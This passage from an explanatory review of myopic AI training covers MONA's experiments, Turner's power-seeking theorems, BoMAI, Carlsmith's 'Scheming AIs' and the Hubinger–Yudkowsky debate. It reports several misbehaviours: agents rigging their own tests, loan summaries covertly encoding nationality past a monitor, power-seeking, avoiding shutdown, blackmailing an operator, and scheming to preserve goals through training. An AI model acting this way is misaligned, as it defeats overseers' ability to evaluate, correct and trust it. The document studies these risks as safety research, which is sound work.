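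Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch, because early steps can undermine whatever will evaluate the later ones, and a long plan can lead into situations nobody has seen before. They compare this with a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, and people understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Go defines winning exactly, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. But when the reward is flawed, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling strategy with a high score is brilliant or a hack. Developers usually fix a reward after they notice bad behaviour, so a hack that nobody notices goes uncorrected.

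### One reward and one forecast

In each state s, MONA looks for the action a with the highest

Score = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward from the environment, and rᴬ is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The sum excludes rewards from later steps, as if γ were 0.

The formula has the same shape as a one-step search with a value function, with rᴬ in place of γV. But an agent usually learns V from the rewards it later collects, whereas the overseer must set rᴬ by judging how good an action looks, without checking what it led to. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of the method's developers, describes the target as a human's sense of whether actions are generally good. An overseer can base this judgement on a written rule, a language model's opinion or an entire research project. The agent may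 also explain its action first, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead.

A step ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from the environment that its policy could take into account. For a language-model agent, a step is usually one turn.

Training can also cover more than one step. In *M-step myopia*, the agent maximises

Score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹r_M + rᴬ

where the approval now concerns whatever comes after the M steps. M = 1 is MONA, and an M that covers the whole episode is ordinary reinforcement learning. (As printed in the paper, the sum has M + 1 rewards. The appendix treats M = 1 as MONA, which fits a sum of M.)

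Unlike a discount factor, M sets a hard cutoff, but later rewards still have some indirect influence if M is more than 1. With M = 2, the agent takes account of the reward at step 2 when it chooses its action at step 1. That reward depends on its action at step 2, which it will choose by looking ahead to step 3. Farquhar and colleagues find the effect hard to predict, though they think it is probably more benign than optimising for the later rewards directly. A longer horizon doesn't always increase total reward. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent with M = 1 collects 91 points and an agent with M = 2 collects −91, because the action that looks best over two steps turns out badly on the third.

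### What the agent has a reason to influence

The main theoretical result about MONA, Theorem 3.1, uses a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to something that counts toward its score.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Every state produces a reward that counts, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. With MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count towards the current action, which affects both through the current state. The agent therefore has control incentives on those three variables and on nothing later.

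This still gives the agent a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action, but no reason to use that action to set up high approval for later ones.

The result requires that no arrow run from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see how an action turns out before rating it, the action's consequences affect the score, and the agent again has a reason to control them. The theorem also concerns only what training rewards, so a trained agent may still do things that training gives it no incentive to do.

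### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the coding experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a short Python problem and then a program to solve it. Another copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. The reward for the program is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 points per character for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

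After about 500 training steps (updates to the model, not decisions), the ordinary agent was hacking heavily. Given the problem of sorting a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting saved 8 characters, worth 0.016 points, and the program still passed every test. Later in training, its programs just returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on self-written tests but lower on a separate set of good tests.

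In the second experiment, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. The researchers rigged the data so that accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones is always correct, while deciding by cash flow is correct only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3). Another model reads the summary and deducts up to 1 point for references to nationality.

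Both kinds of agent lost almost no reward to these deductions. The ordinary agents still made almost perfect decisions, because they had learned to describe the same finances more negatively if the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply. The MONA agents were about as accurate as an agent can be without using nationality, and the change did not affect their performance.

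To check that this hack took two steps, the researchers gave the summaries to a copy of Gemini that hadn't gone through the training. Early in training, the copy could exploit the ordinary agent's summaries nearly as well as the agent itself. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that the agent had learned to write and read its own code. The penalty for mentioning nationality doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentions earned points, and the agent still hid the nationality. They suspect that Gemini avoided the subject before training.

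Both language-model experiments have only two steps, and Gemini could write usable summaries and programs from the start. The experiments show that MONA can remove a hack, but they are a weak test of whether approval can guide an agent through a long task.

The third setting, *Camera Dropbox*, allows episodes of up to 50 moves, but it is a toy environment on a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera ends the episode when a box enters the hole in plain view. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can score with both. The researchers calculated the approval from the behaviour they wanted, sometimes adding random noise.

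Agents with M = 1 and accurate approval learned the intended behaviour, and hacking became more likely as M increased. With noisy approval, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which they performed well without hacking. In versions where it took two or three boxes to block the camera, agents could look further ahead before they began to hack. In a real task nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

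Another experiment trained a neural network in Camera Dropbox, starting from a policy that always hacked. MONA replaced the hack with the intended behaviour about as quickly as it taught that behaviour from scratch. MONA therefore doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering hacks.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning for a penny. The agents attempted to coordinate but stopped, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

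### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA failed when the researchers changed the source of approval in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later step, but it could still influence the copy. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, the copy's decisions followed the tone, and the hack returned even though the agent was optimising only one step.

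Farquhar and colleagues rank possible sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive, so the researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. An overseer could also hand the forecast to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might then notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would do well. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still. If the overseer actually plays out the whole task and adds up the rewards, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

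In the post announcing the method, Farquhar and colleagues list prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval. The paper's example suggests that avoiding direct observation of outcomes isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. An accurate forecast that nobody can explain can reward a hack almost as well as the outcome would.

The same problem appears in the mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the optimal value function for some reward, MONA finds the best behaviour for that reward. They use the Bellman argument for one-step search and offer the result as evidence that MONA can perform well. But if the reward is flawed and hacking is the best way to earn it, perfect forecasts of that reward will lead a one-step agent to the hack, so MONA is safe only if the overseer forecasts what people want.

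An agent trained with MONA may miss good strategies because it relies on what an overseer can foresee. An overseer would hardly have approved AlphaGo's surprising move, for example, so such an agent would be unlikely to learn it. The agent could still do better than a human expert. If the approval accurately estimates what the expert would go on to achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring was enough.

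In Camera Dropbox the researchers could calculate the approval exactly. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried using approval from a learned model instead. Heath first checked the original comparison using the data released with MONA. The ordinary neural-network agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath didn't retrain these agents, so this check confirms the recorded results but isn't an independent replication.

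For the learned approval, Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The reward was the difference between their predictions. The best agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training. The runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. A classifier also needs labelled examples of hacking. These are easy to produce in a grid, but MONA is meant for hacks that people can't recognise and so couldn't label.

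### How much fits into one step

MONA's protection also depends on where a step ends. Suppose an agent writes a program that makes all T moves of an episode, and the environment pays out the total when the program finishes. Like a macro-action, the program counts as one step, and afterwards the overseer has nothing left to forecast. Therefore

rᴵ(s₁, program) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, and rᴬ = 0

The one-step score is now the ordinary return for the whole episode. An agent that maximises it will behave like one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and will use the same hacks.

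Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent in Camera Dropbox can push a box into the hole in 5 moves, or block the camera and score with both boxes in 15. If it makes one move towards either plan and then switches to the other, it needs 2 extra moves in total.

| What counts as one step | Source of the forecast | Score for starting the intended plan | Score for starting the hack | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
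| One move | An overseer who expects one box | −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95 | −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93 | Intended plan |
| One move | A perfect forecast of the flawed reward | −0.01 + 1.84 = 1.83 | −0.01 + 1.86 = 1.85 | Hack |
| The whole episode | None needed | 0.95 | 1.85 | Hack |

When one step covers the whole episode, an overseer can still prevent the hack by marking the program down by more than 0.9 points. But that requires recognising the hack in the program, and the advantage of MONA was that the overseer didn't have to.

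Farquhar and colleagues give an example that depends on step size in the same way. An agent trained to make money discovers ransomware. Ordinary training might teach it to compress the malicious code so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA it has no reason to learn this, because compression doesn't make the action look more useful, even to an overseer who has never considered the possibility. But if a single step were long enough to compress the code, send it and collect the ransom, the money would be part of the immediate reward.

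They therefore advise developers to keep each step well short of the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm, and no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Many environments have a natural unit, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request. A weak agent can take long steps, but a much more capable one may need very short steps, and they don't know how short. When a reader of the announcement asked about agents that operate a computer, a reply recommended steps of perhaps 100 clicks or similar actions for agents of modest ability. It also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each step. This is a small exception to the rule about outcomes, but it should prevent many simple mistakes.

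Neither limit translates into a fixed number of tokens or seconds. If the agent can do unacceptable harm with a single command, such as one that deletes a company's database, no step is small enough to be safe, and the developers have to block the command or require permission for it. A step size can also become unsafe when developers switch to a better model, because the new model can do more in one turn.

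MONA has to keep its horizon short, where the horizon is the number of decisions over which training passes back real rewards. Clock time doesn't matter for this purpose. MONA gives the first of two steps no credit for what the second earns, even if they are a year apart.

MONA doesn't limit the consequence horizon, either. Suppose a forestry agent recommends planting oaks, and the overseer approves because the timber will be valuable in a hundred years. The agent has optimised a single step, and by Carlsmith's convention its objective horizon is short, but the oaks will still grow for decades. MONA allows far-reaching consequences that the overseer foresees and likes. It doesn't prevent unforeseen ones, such as a disease that arrives with the seedlings, but only stops training from rewarding the agent for them later.

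### Ngo's objection

Years before MONA, Richard Ngo argued that this kind of training loses much of its safety advantage once the approval is good enough to be useful. His *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020) points out that an agent can do well on long tasks only if the overseer approves of actions according to their long-run results. To predict what will earn approval, the agent then has to work out those results itself. Money, access and influence help with almost any long-run goal, so an overseer who judges long-run usefulness well will tend to approve of acquiring them, and the agent would learn to seek power through a series of approved steps.

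Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, agreed that myopic training needn't produce myopic cognition, but replied that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in an ordinary reward. If an agent maximises a slightly wrong reward over a long period, gaining control of more resources is often the best way to increase the total, even though nobody intended to reward it. With approval, a small mistake usually makes the agent choose a slightly worse action. It would learn to seize control only if the overseer highly rated actions that did so.

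Shah's argument is strongest when a bad action looks bad by itself. An overseer who would refuse an agent's request for control of every server might still approve fifty separate requests for access to one more, each with a good reason. Farquhar and colleagues accept in their announcement that every step towards a disastrous hack might seem best to the people judging it. They expect this to be rare compared with hacks an agent finds by optimising for them, but have no proof.

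Farquhar and colleagues also discuss a concern that they trace largely to discussions such as Ngo's. An agent's goals may differ from the reward it was trained on, and it could reason about those goals while it works, then choose a single action that commits its later selves to its own plan. MONA doesn't reward it for doing so, but the agents that do best in training for other reasons might also be the kind that think this way. Farquhar and colleagues call the concern reasonable but don't think it will necessarily happen. Their experiments can't settle the question, because the network that unlearned its hack was playing a game on a four-by-four grid that didn't require it to have goals beyond the episode or to hide them.

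## Power-seeking and deception

People who recommend short-horizon agents are often worried about two strategies more ambitious than rigging a test. An agent might gather money, computing power or influence because these help with almost any goal. It might also behave well during training so that people deploy it with its goals unchanged, and then pursue those goals. Both strategies require the agent to give something up now for a later gain, so an agent should reject them if the gain comes too late to affect its score.

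### Power and the discount factor

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they assign rewards to all states at random, calculate how much the best possible behaviour would earn from the next step onwards, and average over the possible assignments:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

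R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can move to a second state and stay in whichever is better has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. If it can visit the second state but has to return at the next step, its power depends on γ. Its power is still close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, because only the next step counts. It falls close to 7/12 when γ is near 1, because the agent can spend at most half its time in the second state.

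A short-sighted agent may still want power if it can use it immediately. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that more short-sighted agents might tend to accumulate short-term power, while far-sighted agents might tend to accumulate long-term power.

Whether an agent gives up anything to keep its options open also depends on γ. Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads through one state to another, where the agent stays forever. The right path leads through one state to a choice of two, and the agent can stay forever in either. If the rewards are random as before, the right path is better this often:

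| γ | Chance that the path with more options is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 67% |

At γ = 0, the agent compares only the first state on each path, so the extra option makes no difference. Even a small γ shifts the comparison slightly toward the path with the extra option.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for every γ from 0 to 1. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal at least as often across all the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. But the copy has to match step for step, and few environments are that symmetrical.

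Their more widely applicable results assume γ = 1, meaning here that the agent maximises its long-run average reward and ignores temporary rewards. Suppose such an agent can end up permanently in any of 1,000 states, one of which is being shut down. Shutdown is the best outcome only if it has the highest of the 1,000 rewards, so the agent will usually avoid it. Similarly, most reward functions for the video game Pac-Man favour staying alive, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

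Turner and colleagues don't prove that optimal agents behave this way when γ is slightly below 1. They show that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that clearly gains power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But gaining power isn't always optimal. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) is the better of two choices for only a third of random rewards. They conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

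The theorems also cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Real agents are rarely optimal, and designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### When acquiring resources pays

A simple example shows how long a horizon has to be before acquiring resources is worthwhile. Suppose an agent can work directly and earn 1 point an hour. Or it can spend 10 hours acquiring resources, such as extra servers, which earns nothing, and then earn 3 points an hour. Over T hours, direct work earns T points and acquiring first earns 3(T − 10), provided T is at least 10. Acquiring is better when

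3(T − 10) > T, or T > 15 hours

If the agent needs only one hour to acquire the same resources, the threshold falls to 1.5 hours.

| Objective horizon | Direct work | Acquiring takes 10 hours | Acquiring takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 0 | 21 |
| 15 hours | 15 | 15 | 42 |
| 20 hours | 20 | 30 | 57 |

An eight-hour limit therefore removes the slow agent's reason to acquire resources but not the fast agent's. A designer who tests the limit on today's model can't assume it will work on a successor that needs a tenth of the time. How much time a better model saves depends on what takes up the ten hours. A faster agent may finish in minutes if the hours go to writing code, but thinking faster won't help much if they go to waiting for a bank to approve an account.

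In general, if acquiring resources takes a hours and then multiplies the agent's earnings by k, the threshold is ak/(k − 1) hours. With a = 10, the threshold is 20 hours if the resources double earnings and about 11 if they multiply earnings by ten. However useful the resources are, it never drops below ten hours, because resources that arrive after the cutoff are worthless to the agent.

Smooth discounting doesn't have this advantage. If the agent discounts by γ per hour and works indefinitely, acquiring the resources is better once 3γ¹⁰ exceeds 1, at γ ≈ 0.896. The effective horizon at that point is 9.6 hours, shorter than the 10 hours the acquisition takes. If the resources raised earnings to 1,000 points an hour, an effective horizon of about two hours would be enough.

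A limit on how many decisions ahead an agent looks can fail to prevent power-seeking, even if the agent is slow. Suppose an agent looks only one decision ahead but can choose between two programs that each run for 20 hours. The first works directly throughout. The second acquires resources for 10 hours and uses them for the remaining 10. If the agent's score includes everything a program earns, and the first program earns 20 points and the second 30, the agent chooses the second. Acquiring and using the resources is a single macro-action, so the delay before they bring any benefit falls inside one decision.

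Stopping the agent early doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose its operators switch it off after ten hours but grade it on everything its work has earned by hour 40. If the servers earn 3 points an hour without the agent, acquiring them is worth 90 points over the remaining 30 hours, while ten hours of direct work is worth 10. The agent has a reason to acquire resources because the objective horizon is 40 hours, although the plan lasts only 10.

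### An agent in a sealed room

A designer doesn't have to guess how fast an agent will be if the agent can't use outside resources until its score is final. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a system with this restriction, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts only by printing text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward. The episode also has a time limit. BoMAI plans over all the steps in the current episode and ignores rewards in later episodes.

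BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards for the episode are fixed. Taking over the outside world would therefore earn it no reward in that episode. In the server example, the ten hours of acquisition couldn't begin until the episode was over, so shortening them to one second wouldn't help the agent. The argument doesn't depend on the number of steps in an episode or on how far ahead BoMAI plans within it. Cohen and colleagues express it in a causal diagram like the one for MONA, with no path from BoMAI's action through the outside world to a reward in the current episode.

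But BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it could learn a false model in which the outside world is useful to it. For example, its model might equate reward with whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. BoMAI would then have a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and starting something that tampers with that memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does.

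Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour hypotheses that need little memory to simulate an episode. They multiply a hypothesis's initial probability by a number β between 0 and 1 for each extra unit of memory, so with β = 0.5, ten extra units make it about a thousand times less likely. Simulating a hypothesis in which outside events change the current rewards requires tracking the outside world during the episode. Simulating the correct hypothesis should need less memory, because the outside world can be treated as frozen until the door opens.

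Cohen and colleagues' safety theorem states that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses approaches 1. The theorem assumes that harmful hypotheses need more memory than harmless ones. The evidence they give for this is indirect. Among well-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. The performance results also assume that one of BoMAI's hypotheses is true, which requires so many hypotheses that no computer could run the algorithm.

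The theorem does not cover the period before BoMAI settles on harmless hypotheses. For that period there is only an informal argument that BoMAI will learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans involving it.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss blackmail, in which BoMAI could threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They don't consider this very dangerous because BoMAI needs the operator to carry out the threat. The operator can prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. This seems less reassuring if BoMAI can mislead the operator about which actions are harmful.

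The reward the operator gives also depends on whether an answer seems right, so a convincing but wrong medical recommendation could earn the maximum reward and then hurt people for years. The room limits which outside outcomes BoMAI has a reason to pursue, but the consequence horizon of its advice can be as long as anyone else's. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that sends emails or runs commands on the internet during its episode, because the effects of those actions can affect its rewards before they are final.

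### Good behaviour as an investment

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* uses *scheming* to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. *Non-myopia stories* gives an example, based on an argument by Hubinger, of a stamp-collecting AI that wants only blue stamps although its training rewards every colour. If the AI cares only about today, it passes up other stamps and earns a low reward, so training changes it. If it cares about blue stamps indefinitely, it has a reason to collect every colour for now, so that training doesn't change its goal and it can pursue blue stamps once nobody is modifying it.

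Scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the incentivized episode. Carlsmith argues that training gives no direct pressure towards such goals, because updates to the AI can't depend on what happens after the episode. Training also penalises these goals if they make the AI sacrifice reward now. In his example, an AI has five minutes to solve a maths problem but spends them writing a letter to the world, asking people to solve it in the next century. The letter may make an eventual solution more likely, but the AI gets no reward in training.

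Carlsmith says that this basic argument applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes, since neither rewards an AI for caring about distant galaxies five trillion years from now. But a longer episode creates other dangers. An AI that wants only reward within a month-long episode would still have a reason to seek power by helping to seize control of the reward process, if this would pay off within the month.

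Long-term goals may arise even without direct pressure towards them. Carlsmith points out that goals don't normally come with time limits. "Solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for the maths AI to learn, and an AI with that goal may still care about the answer after its five minutes are up. Making it stop caring at the end of the episode could take extra work that nobody knows how to do.

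Time units make this harder because the incentivized episode has a length in calendar time, but an AI may learn to think in tokens, simulated steps or clicks. Suppose training teaches an assistant to finish its tasks within 100 clicks. If a user later waits a week between replies, those 100 clicks could span months. The problem is similar to converting steps into clock time, but here the AI does the converting, and its designers may not know which unit it learned.

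An AI's goals could also change when it thinks about them. Training might first produce a mix of habits and impulses that favour gold coins, and the AI might later conclude that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith compares this to people who adopt very long-term goals after reflecting on ethics. He doesn't put much weight on the comparison, since many people never reflect like this and others do but still choose short-term goals.

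In these cases the long-term goal appears for some other reason, and the AI then realises that good behaviour in training would serve it. In the stamp example, training itself makes the goal longer-term, because an AI that wants blue stamps forever earns more reward today than one that wants them only until tonight. Carlsmith is less sure this can happen. Training usually changes an AI through many tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve its reward. Making the AI care about blue stamps for one more day might not lead it to scheme, especially if people will still be able to modify it that day. He compares finding a tiny adjustment that would make it scheme to finding a tiny change to a family man's brain that would make him devote himself to the distant future. But he doesn't rule it out, because people's intuitions about what many small changes can produce are often wrong.

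Developers can train against long-term goals by offering the AI a choice between a few coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalising it if it waits. Carlsmith thinks this could work while the AI doesn't yet understand that it is in training. An AI that understands this may recognise the offer as a test and take the coins now to protect its long-term goal. Passing the test is then weak evidence of a short objective horizon, because a schemer and an AI that cares only about the episode would both take the coins now.

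Developers may also want their AIs to have long-term goals. A company that wants higher profits next year can't run many year-long training episodes, so it might reward forecast profits instead. Carlsmith warns that rewarding forecasts could instil the wrong long-term goal, because a person who judges a plan in advance may not notice harms that would be obvious three years later. Even in safety training, developers care about consequences after the conversation ends. Carlsmith notes that they want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb, even if the bomb won't go off for a decade.

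### Two ways a one-step agent can wait

An AI that cares only about the present may still act as if it cared about the future. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button earns an agent 1 point now and loses it 10 in the next episode. Not pressing it resembles deception because in both cases the agent gives up reward now and benefits later. Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press the button, and they describe several lines of reasoning that could stop a myopic agent from doing so.

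In one of them, the agent expects its choice to match the previous episode's. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which gives it 1 − 10, or −9 points. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, so it gets 0. Refraining therefore looks 9 points better for the present episode alone, and the agent needs no concern for the next one. The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the two agents make the same choice with probability q, refraining looks better whenever

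−10(1 − q) > 1 − 10q, or q > 0.55

This reasoning depends on the agent's *decision theory*, its rule for turning beliefs and goals into choices. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. The previous agent has already chosen, so pressing adds one point and the agent always presses. Other theories let an agent treat its choice as evidence about similar agents, or choose as if it were deciding for all of them. Two agents with the same objective horizon can therefore behave differently.

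Training also works against refraining. *Non-myopia stories* points out that an agent that gives up a point in the current episode earns less reward, so training tends to remove the habit. The two exceptions are that training may no longer correct the agent after deployment, and that refraining can raise the reward in the current episode if it involves deceiving the trainers.

The other line of reasoning starts with an agent that doesn't know which step it is at. Suppose pressing still earns 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent at a step after 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 50 should press. If it can't tell, it has to consider that it may be one of the agents that lose points. Xu and Hubinger calculate that it will refrain once it puts more than a 10% chance on being past step 1,000. If the agent considers every step of a run equally likely, it presses in a run of 1,100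 steps, where 9% of steps come after step 1,000. In a run of 1,200 steps the share is 17%, so it refrains.

An AI may be similarly unsure whether it is in training or deployment. If it loses little by deceiving in training and gains a lot by deceiving in deployment, a small chance that it is in deployment can make deception worthwhile, even if it doesn't care about later episodes. A clock might solve the toy problem, but it wouldn't help an AI that suspects that its clock and everything else it sees are part of a test.

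Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent following it would never cooperate with copies of itself, always assume it knows who it is, and never turn itself into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory comes close, but an agent using it may have a reason to replace it, because agents with other theories do better in some situations. One commenter on their post thought making an AI reason this way would probably be about as hard as aligning it.

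An agent that has the right decision theory and doesn't care about the future might still not press the button. Its goal could be "do not press the button", in which case it would refrain at every step without considering the next. Xu and Hubinger think such goals are unlikely to matter in practice, but an agent with a short objective horizon can still have a bad goal.

### Selection over many episodes

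In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues used two simple tests to check whether learning algorithms respond to rewards that a one-step learner should ignore. The first is a prediction problem in which the system can sometimes change the data it will see later, making its future predictions easier, but gains nothing at the current step by doing so. The second is the take-or-give game described earlier, which a learner passes if it always takes.

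*Non-myopia stories* then adds an outer training loop, which selects among learners over a longer period, as in the example of the hundred stamp collectors. It reports that this sometimes brought back the incentive to help later rounds, in both the prediction problem and the game.

With the payoffs given earlier, training on daily rewards favours taking 1 point over giving the next day's agent 10. But suppose the outer loop compares learners by their totals over 50 days. A learner that always takes collects 50 points. One that always gives collects nothing on the first day and 10 points on each of the other 49, for a total of 490. The outer loop therefore selects the learner that gives, although the inner loop never rewards giving.

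The outer loop selects for an objective horizon of 50 days even though the inner loop's training window is one day. Engineers can also act as an outer loop when they try several training settings and keep the model that performed best over a month. *Non-myopia stories* notes that such selection chooses among few models, and that nobody knows whether it is strong enough to produce long-term behaviour. Still, to work out how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking, a developer has to include every comparison that decides which agent is kept, as well as the reward for each step.

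### Can a myopic agent design something far-reaching?

Even if developers could build an agent with a short objective horizon, it might not be able to do the work they need. Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in November 2021, in the comments on Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (as evhub, 2021). The post proposes finding a simple class of agents that can do everything people need from an advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive them. Hubinger's best guess is a myopic agent that cares only about its next action.

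Yudkowsky replied that this assumed away the hard part. He thought a useful AI would have to perform some large task that keeps the world safe from other AIs, such as designing a *nanosystem*, a machine built at the scale of molecules. A working design has to produce the right effects in the physical world over hours and days, so someone has to do far-sighted work. In Yudkowsky's view, it doesn't matter whether the parts that do this work are short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that a computer's transistors don't represent the future.

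Hubinger answered that his agent would reason about the future as much as it needed to. It would be myopic because its goal concerned only which action it took, not what the action led to. His example is an agent that tries to match what HCH would do. HCH is an imaginary group in which a person answers questions with help from copies of the same person, each of whom can consult further copies. If HCH would produce a good nanosystem design, the agent has to work out the same design. But it has no reason to sabotage its answer or trick its overseers to get some later result.

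Another participant summarised Yudkowsky's view as a kind of conservation law, under which an AI whose plans reliably bring about chosen distant effects must have reasoned about distant effects. Yudkowsky endorsed the summary. Hubinger also accepted the law, but thought it had nothing to do with myopia as Hubinger meant it. John Wentworth, who also took part, thought the dispute was about a narrower claim, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, that a myopic agent can't solve a problem that requires far-sighted work. Hubinger rejected this claim.

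A commenter called dxu, arguing from Yudkowsky's position, said that imitation only moves the danger elsewhere. A faithful imitator of HCH will deceive people if HCH would, and an imitator too crude to reproduce deception will probably also be too crude to reproduce the planning that made HCH useful. Hubinger replied that developers should imitate something that doesn't deceive. They can't use HCH directly, because consulting so many people would take far too long.

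When dxu asked in what sense such a far-sighted reasoner was still myopic, Hubinger weakened his case by replying that it was non-deceptive. If "myopic" means "non-deceptive", then myopic agents don't deceive by definition, and the claim gives no information about how to build one. His other definition, that a myopic agent's goal concerns only its own action, avoids this circularity, so he has to argue that such agents don't deceive.

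Richard Ngo objected that an AI trained to imitate HCH might adopt HCH's long-term goals, since imitating HCH already requires long-term planning. Hubinger agreed that simple training on imitation would probably produce an AI with a different goal that happens to lead to similar behaviour. His plan relies on further steps, including tools to check whether an AI belongs to the safe class, which researchers would still have to develop. In the exchange he defended only the claim that safe agents of this kind could exist. Yudkowsky expected a faithful enough copy of a trusted person to arrive many years too late, and imperfect copies to become lethal if people relied on them for vast amounts of work.

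Carlsmith sides partly with Hubinger, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars in a year, legally and ethically, and ask an AI for one step at a time. The AI cares only about the reward you give for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If you can tell which steps are good, its best strategy is to suggest steps that really do lead to a billion dollars. It then does superhuman long-term planning for the sake of a short-term reward.

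The example relies on your judgement, as MONA relies on the overseer's. If you can't tell which plans are ethical, you might reward one that involves seizing power. Carlsmith considers a milder failure, in which the AI persuades you to reward plans that are attractive but useless, rather than plans for a takeover. He also accepts that people might be unable to check a nanosystem design at all, and that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term planner into a dangerous long-term one.

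Yudkowsky is right that a short objective horizon doesn't limit how far ahead an agent reasons or how long its designs affect the world. But Hubinger is right that an agent can reason about distant effects without wanting them, just as a chess player can work out her opponent's best plan without wanting it to succeed. Whether training can reliably keep a powerful AI from wanting the distant effects it reasons about is an empirical question, and nobody in the exchange offered an experiment that would settle it.

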